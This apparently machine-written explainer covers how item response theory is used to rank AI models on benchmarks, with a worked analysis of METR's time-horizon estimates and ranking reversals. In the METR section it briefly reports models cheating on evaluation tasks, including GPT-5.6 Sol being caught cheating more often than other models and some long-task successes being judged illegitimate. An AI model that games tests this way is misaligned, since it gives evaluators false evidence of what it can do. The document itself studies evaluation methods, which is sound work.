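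P = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Discrimination controls how sharply P changes with ability. If an AI model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, its chance of success is 88% when discrimination is 2 and 62% when it is 0.5. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the formula reduces to the Rasch model.

The three-parameter model, or 3PL, adds a lower limit for guessing:

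P = guessing + (1 − guessing) × 2PL probability

On a four-option item with a guessing value of 0.25, an AI model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, instead of the 50% it would have if the guessing value were zero.

### From results to abilities

Fitting starts with a response matrix, which has a row for each AI model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for right or wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) fitted the 2PL to results from 24 AI models on ProofGrid, a set of logic tasks that a program grades. A 400-item task gives 9,600 results for estimating 824 numbers: 24 abilities, 400 difficulties and 400 discriminations.

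They first dropped items that every AI model solved or every AI model failed. The fitting procedure holds the abilities fixed while it adjusts each item's difficulty and discrimination to better match the results. It then holds the items fixed and adjusts each ability, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

After each round, the procedure rescales the abilities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A convention like this is necessary because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This rescaling also means that an ability of 1 in one fit is not comparable with an ability of 1 in another.

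Arkoudas and Batzoglou also penalised extreme values. Without a penalty, fitting would keep raising the discrimination of an item that the 12 most able AI models solved and the other 12 failed, because a steeper curve always matches those results better.

The most useful fit check for a suspected reversal is to compare each AI model's predicted and actual scores separately on easy and hard items. Another check is to look for groups of items that share something besides the main ability. In one ProofGrid task, related problems seemed to depend on the same tricks, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou fitted each family separately.

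Held-out prediction is a more demanding check. The evaluator hides a fifth of the results, fits the model to the rest, predicts the hidden ones, and repeats this until every result has been hidden once. The usual measure is log loss, the average of −log(probability assigned to the actual result), and lower is better. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) used this method to compare fits with 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and chose five. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) used it to choose between ways of scoring answers and found that right-or-wrong scoring predicted best.

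*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) instead held out whole AI models and fitted the 2PL to others on eight safety benchmarks. This tests whether the item estimates carry over to new AI models.

Item response models are quick to fit, so there is little reason to fit only one version. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted one-, two- and three-parameter models to each of 53 sets of results, 159 fits in all, in under an hour of processor time. Running the AI models to get those results had taken about 280 hours on graphics processors.

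### Why one ability gives one order

Suppose that each AI model has a single ability, and that the chance of success on every item rises with that ability. The curve can have a different shape for each item. If A has more ability than B, then for every item i

P(A solves i) > P(B solves i)

An expected score on a set of items is the average of these probabilities. Adding up the inequalities over any set S, and dividing by the number of items in it, gives

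A's expected score on S > B's expected score on S

S can be the easy items, the hard items or any mixture, so A has the higher expected score on each. If A has the higher expected score on easy items but B does on hard ones, the starting assumption is false. Either the two AI models differ in something besides one ability, or success on some items doesn't rise with that ability.

This argument covers the Rasch model, the 2PL and the 3PL, as long as every discrimination is positive. An item with a wrong answer key can break that assumption. The argument doesn't depend on the models' particular formulas, or on whether answers to different items are independent.

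The result is about expected scores, so an observed reversal is evidence against a single ability only to the extent that chance can't explain it. The reversal between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on the belief questions is fairly good evidence that something besides one ability contributed to the difference in their scores.

A consistent order on easy and hard items doesn't show that the items measure a single ability. Two AI models can keep the same order at both difficulties and still change places between topics, which would also rule out a single ability.

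### When the curves of two items cross

Discrimination causes a common confusion, because the curves of two items can cross even when the order of the AI models never changes. Take two items that both have a difficulty of 0:

| Ability | Item with discrimination 2 | Item with discrimination 0.5 | Harder item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 62% | discrimination 0.5 |
| −1 | 12% | 38% | discrimination 2 |

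Which of the two items is harder depends on which AI model attempts them, but the same model does better on both. The model with an ability of 1 leads by 76 points on the sharper item and by 24 on the flatter one.

These are item characteristic curves, with ability along the bottom, and they cross at an ability of 0. A reversal appears as crossing success curves, which have difficulty along the bottom. Someone who finds crossing curves in a paper should check the axis labels before drawing conclusions about rankings.

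Crossing item curves complicate the difficulty scale. In the 2PL, an item's difficulty is the ability needed for a 50% chance of success. An AI model with an ability of −1 has a 27% chance on an item of difficulty −0.5 and discrimination 2, but a 38% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5. The item with the lower difficulty is harder for that AI model. An AI model's success rate can therefore rise in places as 2PL difficulty increases, even if the 2PL is exactly right.

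The same effect can shrink a lead. If a test's hard items have low discrimination, the gap between two AI models will be smaller on them, but the same model will still lead.

### Ranking by ability and ranking by accuracy

If all the AI models take the same items, a Rasch fit ranks them exactly as their accuracy does. A 2PL fit may not. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, derive the reason from the equation that determines each ability. Apart from any penalty, the fit chooses the ability at which

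sum of (discrimination × result) = sum of (discrimination × P)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right-hand side rises with ability, so the ranking by ability follows the total of the discriminations of the items each AI model solved.

Suppose a test has ten items with discrimination 2 and ten with discrimination 0.5, all of difficulty 0.

| AI model | Solved, discrimination 2 | Solved, discrimination 0.5 | Total solved | Weighted total | Fitted ability |
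|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 3 | 11 | 17.5 | 0.51 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14.0 | 0.14 |

D is more accurate, but C gets the higher ability. Under the 2PL, the expected scores at these abilities are about 13 items for C and 11 for D, so D's lead in accuracy would have to be due to chance. That is plausible with 20 items but not with 20,000 in the same proportions, because on such a long test the AI model with the higher ability would almost certainly also be more accurate if the 2PL were right. A large disagreement between the ability and accuracy rankings on a long test is therefore a sign that the 2PL fits badly.

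A 2PL fit weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination, not its difficulty. On a ProofGrid proof-checking task, the fit placed Gemini 3 Pro ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, unlike the ranking by accuracy. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute this to the difficulty of the problems each model solved, but that would explain it only if the harder problems also had higher discrimination.

Qu, Heng and colleagues (May 2026) compared the two rankings on a larger scale in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. They fitted the 2PL to results from 2,211 AI models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, and from 140 AI models on MATH-500. The two rankings agreed less on benchmarks whose items varied more in discrimination. Among the three benchmarks they examined most closely, the models' places changed least on MATH, more on MMLU-Pro and most on GPQA, a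 set of graduate-level science questions.

On MATH, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B both rose substantially when models were ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Qu and colleagues suggest that accuracy may underestimate them. Whether it does depends on whether items with high discrimination deserve the extra weight they get in the ability estimate. An item has high discrimination when success on it correlates strongly with success on the rest of the test, which doesn't make the item more important for a given use.

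Part of the movement on GPQA may also be noise. GPQA is a hard four-option test, and many of these AI models, all evaluated in 2024, probably scored not far above chance. The 2PL does not account for guessing.

The two rankings can also diverge by model family. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each MMLU subject separately, using the probability that an AI model gave to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. In high school government and politics, AI models with similar average scores fell into several bands of ability, and the upper band was mostly Mistral derivatives. Weighting the scores by discrimination brought the two main bands together, but this follows from the equation above whether or not the families really differ.

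Accuracy and fitted ability each give a model a single score for the whole test, so two models can swap places between the two rankings without their order reversing between easy and hard items.

### How a fit can hide a reversal

A single-ability fit always gives one order, even when the data contain two. Take the first worked example, in which A leads on easy items and B on hard ones. Fitting a Rasch model to equal numbers of easy and hard items, with one difficulty for each group, gives these predictions:

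| AI model | Easy, actual | Easy, predicted | Hard, actual | Hard, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85.4% | 20% | 24.6% |
| B | 84% | 88.6% | 35% | 30.4% |

The fitted model predicts that B will outscore A on both the easy and the hard items. It underestimates A on easy items and overestimates A on hard ones, and does the opposite for B.

A 2PL fit that allows no negative discriminations matches the hard items exactly, but it sets the discrimination of the easy items to zero and predicts that both AI models will score 87% on them. Anyone reading the results would conclude that the easy items are uninformative, even though A leads on them.

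Zeros of this kind are common in real fits. Takayama and Shimizu report a discrimination of zero for 121 of 270 items in high school mathematics and 58 of 100 in college mathematics, but only 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. Many of these items may not separate the AI models. AI models with higher fitted ability could be doing worse on others, so the raw results are worth checking before discarding any items.

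An evaluator who looks only at the average held-out prediction error can also miss the problem. In the example, the true probabilities would have a log loss of 0.478 and the Rasch predictions 0.486. A reversal with leads of 6 and 15 points hardly changes the average, and in a fit to hundreds of AI models, one such pair would make almost no difference. The evaluator should check the prediction errors for the pair at each level of difficulty.

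The Rasch model assumes that the same items are harder for all AI models and that the models keep the same order on every item, so it rules out the crossings that an evaluator may want to study. Sorting items by Rasch difficulty is still reasonable, provided that the evaluator then plots the actual scores of two AI models that were not part of the fit. If the evaluator plotted the fitted probabilities instead, the curves could not cross.

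Sorting items by difficulty can also make a real crossing harder to see. If half of the reference AI models nearly always solve an item and the other half nearly always fail it, the Rasch model assigns it a medium difficulty, although it is easy for the first half and hard for the second.

### What allows a true reversal

The simplest way to allow crossings is to give each AI model its own slope, which determines how fast its success falls as items get harder:

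P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The formula looks like the 2PL, but the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the item. Suppose model A has a slope of 2 and an ability of 0.5, while model B has a slope of 1 and an ability of 1.

| Item difficulty | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | 88% | A by 7 |
| 0 | 73% | 73% | tie |
| 2 | 5% | 27% | B by 22 |

"Ability" here means only the difficulty at which an AI model succeeds half the time, so B's higher ability no longer puts it ahead on every item. When each AI model has its own slope, which AI model does better can depend on the item, but the order of items from easiest to hardest is the same for every AI model. In the 2PL, where each item has its own slope, the order of AI models is the same on every item, but which items are harder can depend on the AI model. In the Rasch model, neither order can change.

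Reversals can also come from different upper limits, such as those caused by formatting failures, from a second ability that matters more on the hard items, or from items that favour some AI models over others. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* rebuilt five benchmarks around items that favour particular model families, and on four of them it found more reversals among near ties than chance would produce.

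Luo and colleagues use a model that allows every item to favour some AI models over others. It places AI models and items on a map and subtracts the distance between them from the log-odds of success:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty − distance

If AI model A has 0.5 units more ability than AI model B but is 0.8 units further from an item, AI model B is more likely to get that item right. The item response model also includes a term for how well each AI model does when a particular answer, such as "Yes" or "B", is correct. Two AI models differed by only 14 right answers out of 5,761, but removing this term's contribution from their scores moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions.

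Any of these explanations can account for a reversal between two groups of items, so a reversal alone doesn't identify the cause. Testing at more levels of difficulty helps distinguish them. If the AI models differ only in slope, both approach 100% as items get easier and the gap disappears. If they have different upper limits, a gap remains even on the easiest items.

Fitting each task separately can also reveal a reversal. On a ProofGrid task that required filling in hidden parts of proofs, Gemini 3 Pro had a fitted ability of 1.43 and GPT-5.2 had 1.11. On a task that required writing proofs in a more austere logical system, GPT-5.2 led by 1.58 to 0.92. The numbers can't be compared across the two scales, but the orders can, and a single fit to both tasks would have given only one order. The tasks differ in kind as well as difficulty, so this is at most weak evidence that difficulty caused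 the reversal.

### Fits with few or related AI models

School tests usually have far more test takers than items. AI benchmarks often have far more items than test takers, which mainly harms the item estimates. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in difficulty and discrimination shrinks with the square root of the number of AI models, while the error in ability shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Halving the error in the item estimates therefore takes about four times as many AI models. Running the same models again can reduce noise but doesn't add test takers.

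With 24 AI models, as in ProofGrid, the 2PL estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from only 24 right-or-wrong results. The penalty on extreme values keeps the estimates stable but doesn't make up for the lack of data, so differences in discrimination between individual items aren't very reliable. Because the 2PL uses discriminations as weights, small differences between its ranking and the ranking by accuracy aren't very reliable either.

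In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, comparing four estimation methods across 18,000 simulated conditions modelled on six popular benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Abilities on real leaderboards often don't follow one, because AI models tend to cluster.

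Qu and colleagues had similar trouble with real data. A standard program for the statistics language R failed to produce estimates on four of their six leaderboard benchmarks. Their own method was much faster and nearly always gave the same abilities from different starting values. The exception was the story-based benchmark MuSR, where some comparisons between starting settings had an average correlation of 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.36. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, a few of the 50 runs must have given very different orders. Fitting the model from several starting points is an easy way to catch this instability.

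Some tools, including the neural estimator introduced in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, also leave out the uncertainty in their estimates. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes a way to add error margins to that estimator without retraining it. Without margins, a ranking by ability can make two AI models look clearly separated when there isn't enough data to distinguish them.

The effective sample is smaller than the number of AI models when many of them are related. Leaderboards contain many variants of the same few base models, and variants of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same items. The design effect for clustered items also applies here as a rough guide. If 1,000 AI models come in families of 20, and the correlation within families is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 models give about as much information on an item as 95 unrelated ones.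 A large family can also skew the difficulty scale towards its own strengths and weaknesses.

Evaluators also use these fits to compare AI models that have taken different items. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations in which the 2PL recovered the true order from incomplete results when average scores did not. But the simulated data came from a 2PL, so there was always one true order. When success curves cross, filling in missing results with a single-ability fit can give the wrong leader on the items that one of the AI models never attempted.

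## A worked case: METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, publishes two time horizons for most of the leading models it measures. The 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Task length is how long a skilled person needs, not how long the AI takes. In late 2025, two models ranked in opposite orders on the two horizons.

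### From task results to a horizon

The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on sources such as experts' estimates. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

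success = σ(slope × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). When t equals h, the bracket is zero and success is 50%. This is the item response model with a model-specific slope, where ln h is ability and ln t is difficulty. Human times set the difficulty scale, so the AI models' results do not affect it.

For each model, METR chooses the values of h and the slope that make that model's results most likely. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight.

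At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so slope × (ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/slope)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1, and a sixteenth if the slope is 0.5. The two published horizons therefore determine the slope, which is ln 4 divided by ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon).

The success rate is an average over tasks that can differ greatly. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

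### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. That was shorter than Codex-Max's 80% horizon, which METR's comparison at the time put at 32 minutes.

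These figures give a slope of 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.85 for Codex-Max, and the following curves:

| Human time | Opus 4.5 | Codex-Max | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96.5% | 98.7% | Codex-Max by 2.2 |
| 8 minutes | 89.1% | 92.9% | Codex-Max by 3.8 |
| 46 minutes | 74.5% | 74.5% | tie |
| 4 hours | 52.7% | 41.7% | Opus 4.5 by 11.0 |
| 16 hours | 33.1% | 17.9% | Opus 4.5 by 15.2 |

The exact crossing point varies with METR's estimates for Codex-Max. METR's evaluation report gives an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which moves the crossing to 39 minutes. A later list pairs the 80% horizon of 32 minutes with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes, which moves the crossing to 49 minutes. The slope is 0.82 in both cases.

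Any two of these curves with different slopes cross somewhere, so the reversal matters only if Codex-Max really did better on short tasks. Its lead on those tasks never reaches 4 points. By the formula for separate samples, detecting a 3.8-point lead at eight minutes with 80% probability would take about 870 tasks of that length, and the whole suite had 170.

### How better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon

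METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off one curve with two parameters, so results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time horizon paper, warned in a note for METR that improving on tasks at the 20% horizon can lower a model's 80% horizon.

Suppose two models attempt equal numbers of tasks at three lengths. They do equally well at the first two lengths, and model E does better at the third.

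| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 10 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| Success at 100 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 1,000 minutes | 10% | 40% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 100 minutes | 267 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 23 minutes | 17 minutes |

E is never worse than D, yet the fit gives E a shorter 80% horizon. The curve flattens to better match E's successes on the longest tasks, so it predicts 84% success on 10-minute tasks, where E scored 90%.

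Something similar may have happened to Opus 4.5. It succeeded on roughly a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours, but on about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. A curve that always falls as tasks get longer can't fit that pattern. The 2-to-4-hour tasks were mostly cybersecurity problems, so the dip may reflect their subject more than their length.

### The confidence intervals

The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for Codex-Max. Opus 4.5's estimated 80% horizon of 27 minutes was well within Codex-Max's interval of 9 to 80 minutes.

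These overlaps don't rule out a difference, because both models took the same tasks and their errors are highly correlated. But if the two 80% horizons are equally uncertain on a log scale, their errors would need an extreme correlation, about 0.98, for Codex-Max's lead to pass the crossover test at the 5% level. Opus 4.5's lead at 50% would need a correlation of about 0.85, which is more plausible.

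METR's standard intervals can't settle this, because METR resamples the task families separately for each model. A proper test would refit both models to the same resamples.

Scoring decisions also affect the measured horizons. Codex-Max's 50% horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR removed seven problematic tasks, and was 3 hours 50 minutes when METR instead counted successes obtained by cheating. Removing the problematic tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so some scoring decisions shift models together and have little effect on their ranking.

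### Failures on very short tasks

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a failure on one pulls the fit strongly toward a shallow slope. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success, a failure adds 6.9 to the log loss, ten times as much as a failure on a task with a 50% chance.

METR measured the effect with Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5. It changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, from 1 hour 10 minutes to over two hours. By these figures, the slope rose from 0.60 to between 0.9 and 1.0, which is more than the difference in slope between Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max.

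Codex-Max succeeded on every task shorter than a minute, while Opus 4.5 failed some. Opus 4.5 may really have been less reliable on trivial tasks, but a success curve that levels off below 100% would describe that better than one with a shallower slope. With a shallower slope, a few failures on one-minute tasks also lower the predicted success rate on half-hour tasks, where the model may have had no such trouble.

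Other reasonable curves include those with a built-in failure rate, thicker tails or no fixed shape. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, which is larger than the disputed 19% lead at 80%.

### Noise in human times and the March 2026 correction

Human task times are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Errors in either direction flatten the fitted curve, because failures on a two-hour task labeled as 30 minutes count as failures on short work, and successes on a three-hour task labeled as eight hours count as successes on long work.

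To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36% and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, which implies a slope of 0.77 instead of 0.60. The method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction in the 50% horizon of anywhere from zero to 60%.

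A systematic error would distort the comparison less. If every task took people twice as long as estimated, both curves would shift together along the time scale and cross at twice the task length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%.

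METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure. Until March 3, 2026, the procedure included a penalty on the square of the slope, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lower 80% horizons generally. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The late-2025 figures for Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max both contain the mistake, so both slopes are probably too shallow.

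### One slope for every model

METR also tested whether models need their own slopes. It removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each model's curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. A single slope shared by all models gave the best predictions on both error measures. METR also tried pulling the separate slopes towards their average, and the predictions improved as the pull got stronger.

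*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) repeated the comparison with 26 AI models and 228 tasks. The shared slope beat model-specific slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

With a shared slope, no two curves can cross, and the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. METR's shared-slope results for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.84. If Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max had that slope and kept their 50% horizons, their 80% horizons would be 55 and 31 minutes, respectively. A full refit would change the 50% horizons too, but whichever model led at 50% would also lead at 80%.

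This is the best evidence against the reversal, though it doesn't prove that all slopes are equal. It shows that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information, at least with this many tasks. A claim that two particular models' curves cross therefore needs evidence beyond their fitted slopes.

Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to distrust small differences in the 80% horizon. They modeled task difficulty as a flexible curve in the time humans need, instead of a straight line in the logarithm of that time, and found that tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Both disputed 80% horizons fall at the upper edge of that range. A tiny difference in success rate can move a horizon by many minutes when difficulty barely changes with task length.

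Repeated attempts don't help much either, because a model's attempts at the same task all have the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if they were independent.

A Bayesian reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 used a version of the 2PL, so it can't produce a crossing either. But it allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. It found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

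That spread makes "80% success" ambiguous. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Another Bayesian model, by a statistician who works with METR, gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. Because the estimates disagree this much, a five-minute difference between two AI models means little.

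### The same pair on a larger set of tasks

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The reversal between the two published horizons disappeared:

| Suite | Level | Opus 4.5 | Codex-Max | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 42 min | Opus 4.5 |
| Original | 80% | 27 min | 32 min | Codex-Max |
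| 1.1 | 50% | 5 h 20 min | 3 h 57 min | Opus 4.5 |
| 1.1 | 80% | 42 min | 41 min | Opus 4.5 |

The new figures also seem to predate the March correction. They still imply slightly different slopes, 0.68 and 0.79, so the curves cross at about 35 minutes, but Codex-Max leads by at most about one percentage point below that. The additional evidence didn't support the original result, though the check isn't fully independent because the two suites share many tasks.

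Opus 4.5 was probably the better model on tasks lasting several hours. There is almost no evidence that Codex-Max was better on short ones, which a reversal would require. An evaluator should treat the two models as tied on short tasks and Opus 4.5 as better on long ones.

### A larger reversal with the same weakness

A newer pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, looks at first like a more convincing example of a reversal. Opus has the longer 50% horizon (12 hours, against 5 hours 50 minutes for Gemini), but Gemini has the longer 80% horizon (1 hour 30 minutes, against 1 hour 10 minutes). The fitted curves cross at a task length of about two hours, and on shorter tasks Gemini's predicted success rate is up to 5.6 percentage points higher.

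But when METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 80% horizon rose above two hours, well past Gemini's. This shows that the reversal depends on results from tasks far shorter than either model's 80% horizon, though it isn't a fair comparison because only Opus's results were adjusted.

The long end of Opus 4.6's curve also depends on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models the change is within 5% to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6, and on another it rose from 25% to 100%.

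Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems of this kind. It suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. As with model E, a few extra successes on long tasks would raise the 50% horizon and flatten the curve.

### Tasks longer than 16 hours

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours from its Time Horizon 1.1 suite are unreliable. METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as likely to have a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When a model rarely fails even the longest tasks, the data provide little evidence of the task length at which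 its success rate would fall to 50%.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. That month, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It had detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model tested with the same basic agent software. Undetected cheating on long tasks would raise and flatten a model's success curve just as real successes would. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the scored successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

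METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

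Adding longer tasks should make 50% horizons above 16 hours easier to estimate. But determining directly which of two models is more reliable on half-hour tasks requires more half-hour tasks and a comparison of the models' actual success rates on them.

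## Testing whether easy and hard items measure the same ability

If a reversal appears again on new items, the hard items may require an ability that the easy ones don't. Some items may also favour one group of AI models, such as those built on the same base model. Either cause can produce the same scores, so a chart of results isn't enough to tell them apart.

### When hard items need a second ability

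Suppose AI models differ in recall and in planning. Easy items depend only on recall, while hard items depend mostly on planning. A multidimensional item response model gives each AI model several abilities, and gives each item a loading on each ability, which is how much the item depends on it:

log(P / (1 − P)) = recall loading × recall + planning loading × planning − difficulty

Suppose the easy items have a loading of 1 on recall and 0 on planning, and a difficulty of 0. The hard items have a loading of 0.4 on recall and 1 on planning, and a difficulty of 1. Model A has a recall ability of 2 and a planning ability of 0, and model B has a recall ability of 1.4 and a planning ability of 1.

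| Items | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 80% | A by 8 |
| Hard | 45% | 64% | B by 19 |

On the hard items, A's log-odds are 0.4 × 2 + 0 − 1 = −0.2, and B's are 0.4 × 1.4 + 1 − 1 = 0.56.

The order reverses because the hard items happen to be the ones that need planning. Difficulty doesn't cause the reversal, since it lowers both models' log-odds by the same amount. If the planning items were much easier, with a difficulty of −1, B would still lead by 93% to 86%. An evaluator can test this explanation with easy planning items and hard recall items. If B leads on planning items of every difficulty, the reversal comes from the items' content.

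A second ability doesn't always reverse the ranking. Model A has 0.6 units more recall and model B has 1 unit more planning, so B leads only on items whose planning loading is more than 0.6 times their recall loading.

In the formula, a surplus of one ability can make up for a shortage of another. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same structure, combining an AI model's abilities, weighted by the item's loadings, into one ability for that item. This combined ability can vary from item to item, so AI models need not rank in the same order on every item, as they would if each had only one ability.

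### Comparing fits with one ability and several

The most direct test is to fit a statistical model in which easy items depend on one ability and hard items on another, and estimate the correlation between the two abilities across many AI models. The evaluator then checks whether this two-ability model predicts answers withheld from the fitting better than a single-ability model does. If the correlation is close to 1 and the predictions are no better, the evaluator has little reason to add a second ability.

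A simpler check needs only the scores. Noise lowers the correlation between easy and hard scores even when both measure the same ability, so the evaluator corrects for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of easy scores × reliability of hard scores)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise. If the observed correlation between easy and hard scores is 0.80 and their reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, the correlation corrected for noise is 0.94. The correction matters most when many AI models score near the floor on the hard items, since those scores are mostly noise.

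Ordinary factor analysis of right-or-wrong answers can find an "easy" factor and a "hard" factor when there is only one ability. It groups items that correlate with one another, and items of similar difficulty can correlate more strongly than items of different difficulty. Suppose 90% of AI models solve one item and 10% solve another. Even if every AI model that solves the hard item also solves the easy one, the correlation between the two is only 0.11, while two items that 90% solve can have a correlation of 1. Item response models avoid this problem by estimating each item's difficulty.

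*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared fits with different numbers of abilities and judged each by how well it predicted held-out results. The data came from 81 AI models on 398 items from HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful or copyrighted material. An AI model passes an item by responding safely.

| Fit | Abilities | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|
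| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, loadings free | 3 | 0.284 |
| 2PL, one ability per type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one ability per harm topic | 7 | 0.255 |

Lower values are better, so fitting several abilities gives the best predictions. But comparing only the 2PL fits would exaggerate the advantage. Adding a lower limit on the probability of success to the single-ability fit, as the 3PL does, achieves about 70% of the improvement from 0.470 to 0.258.

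The fit with free loadings can reproduce any fit with one ability per type of request, but it predicts worse. It estimates 2,631 numbers from 81 AI models, while the fit with one ability per type estimates 1,039. Deciding in advance which items belong together therefore helps when there are few AI models. For a suspected reversal, the natural groups are easy and hard items, or items grouped by the skills they seem to need.

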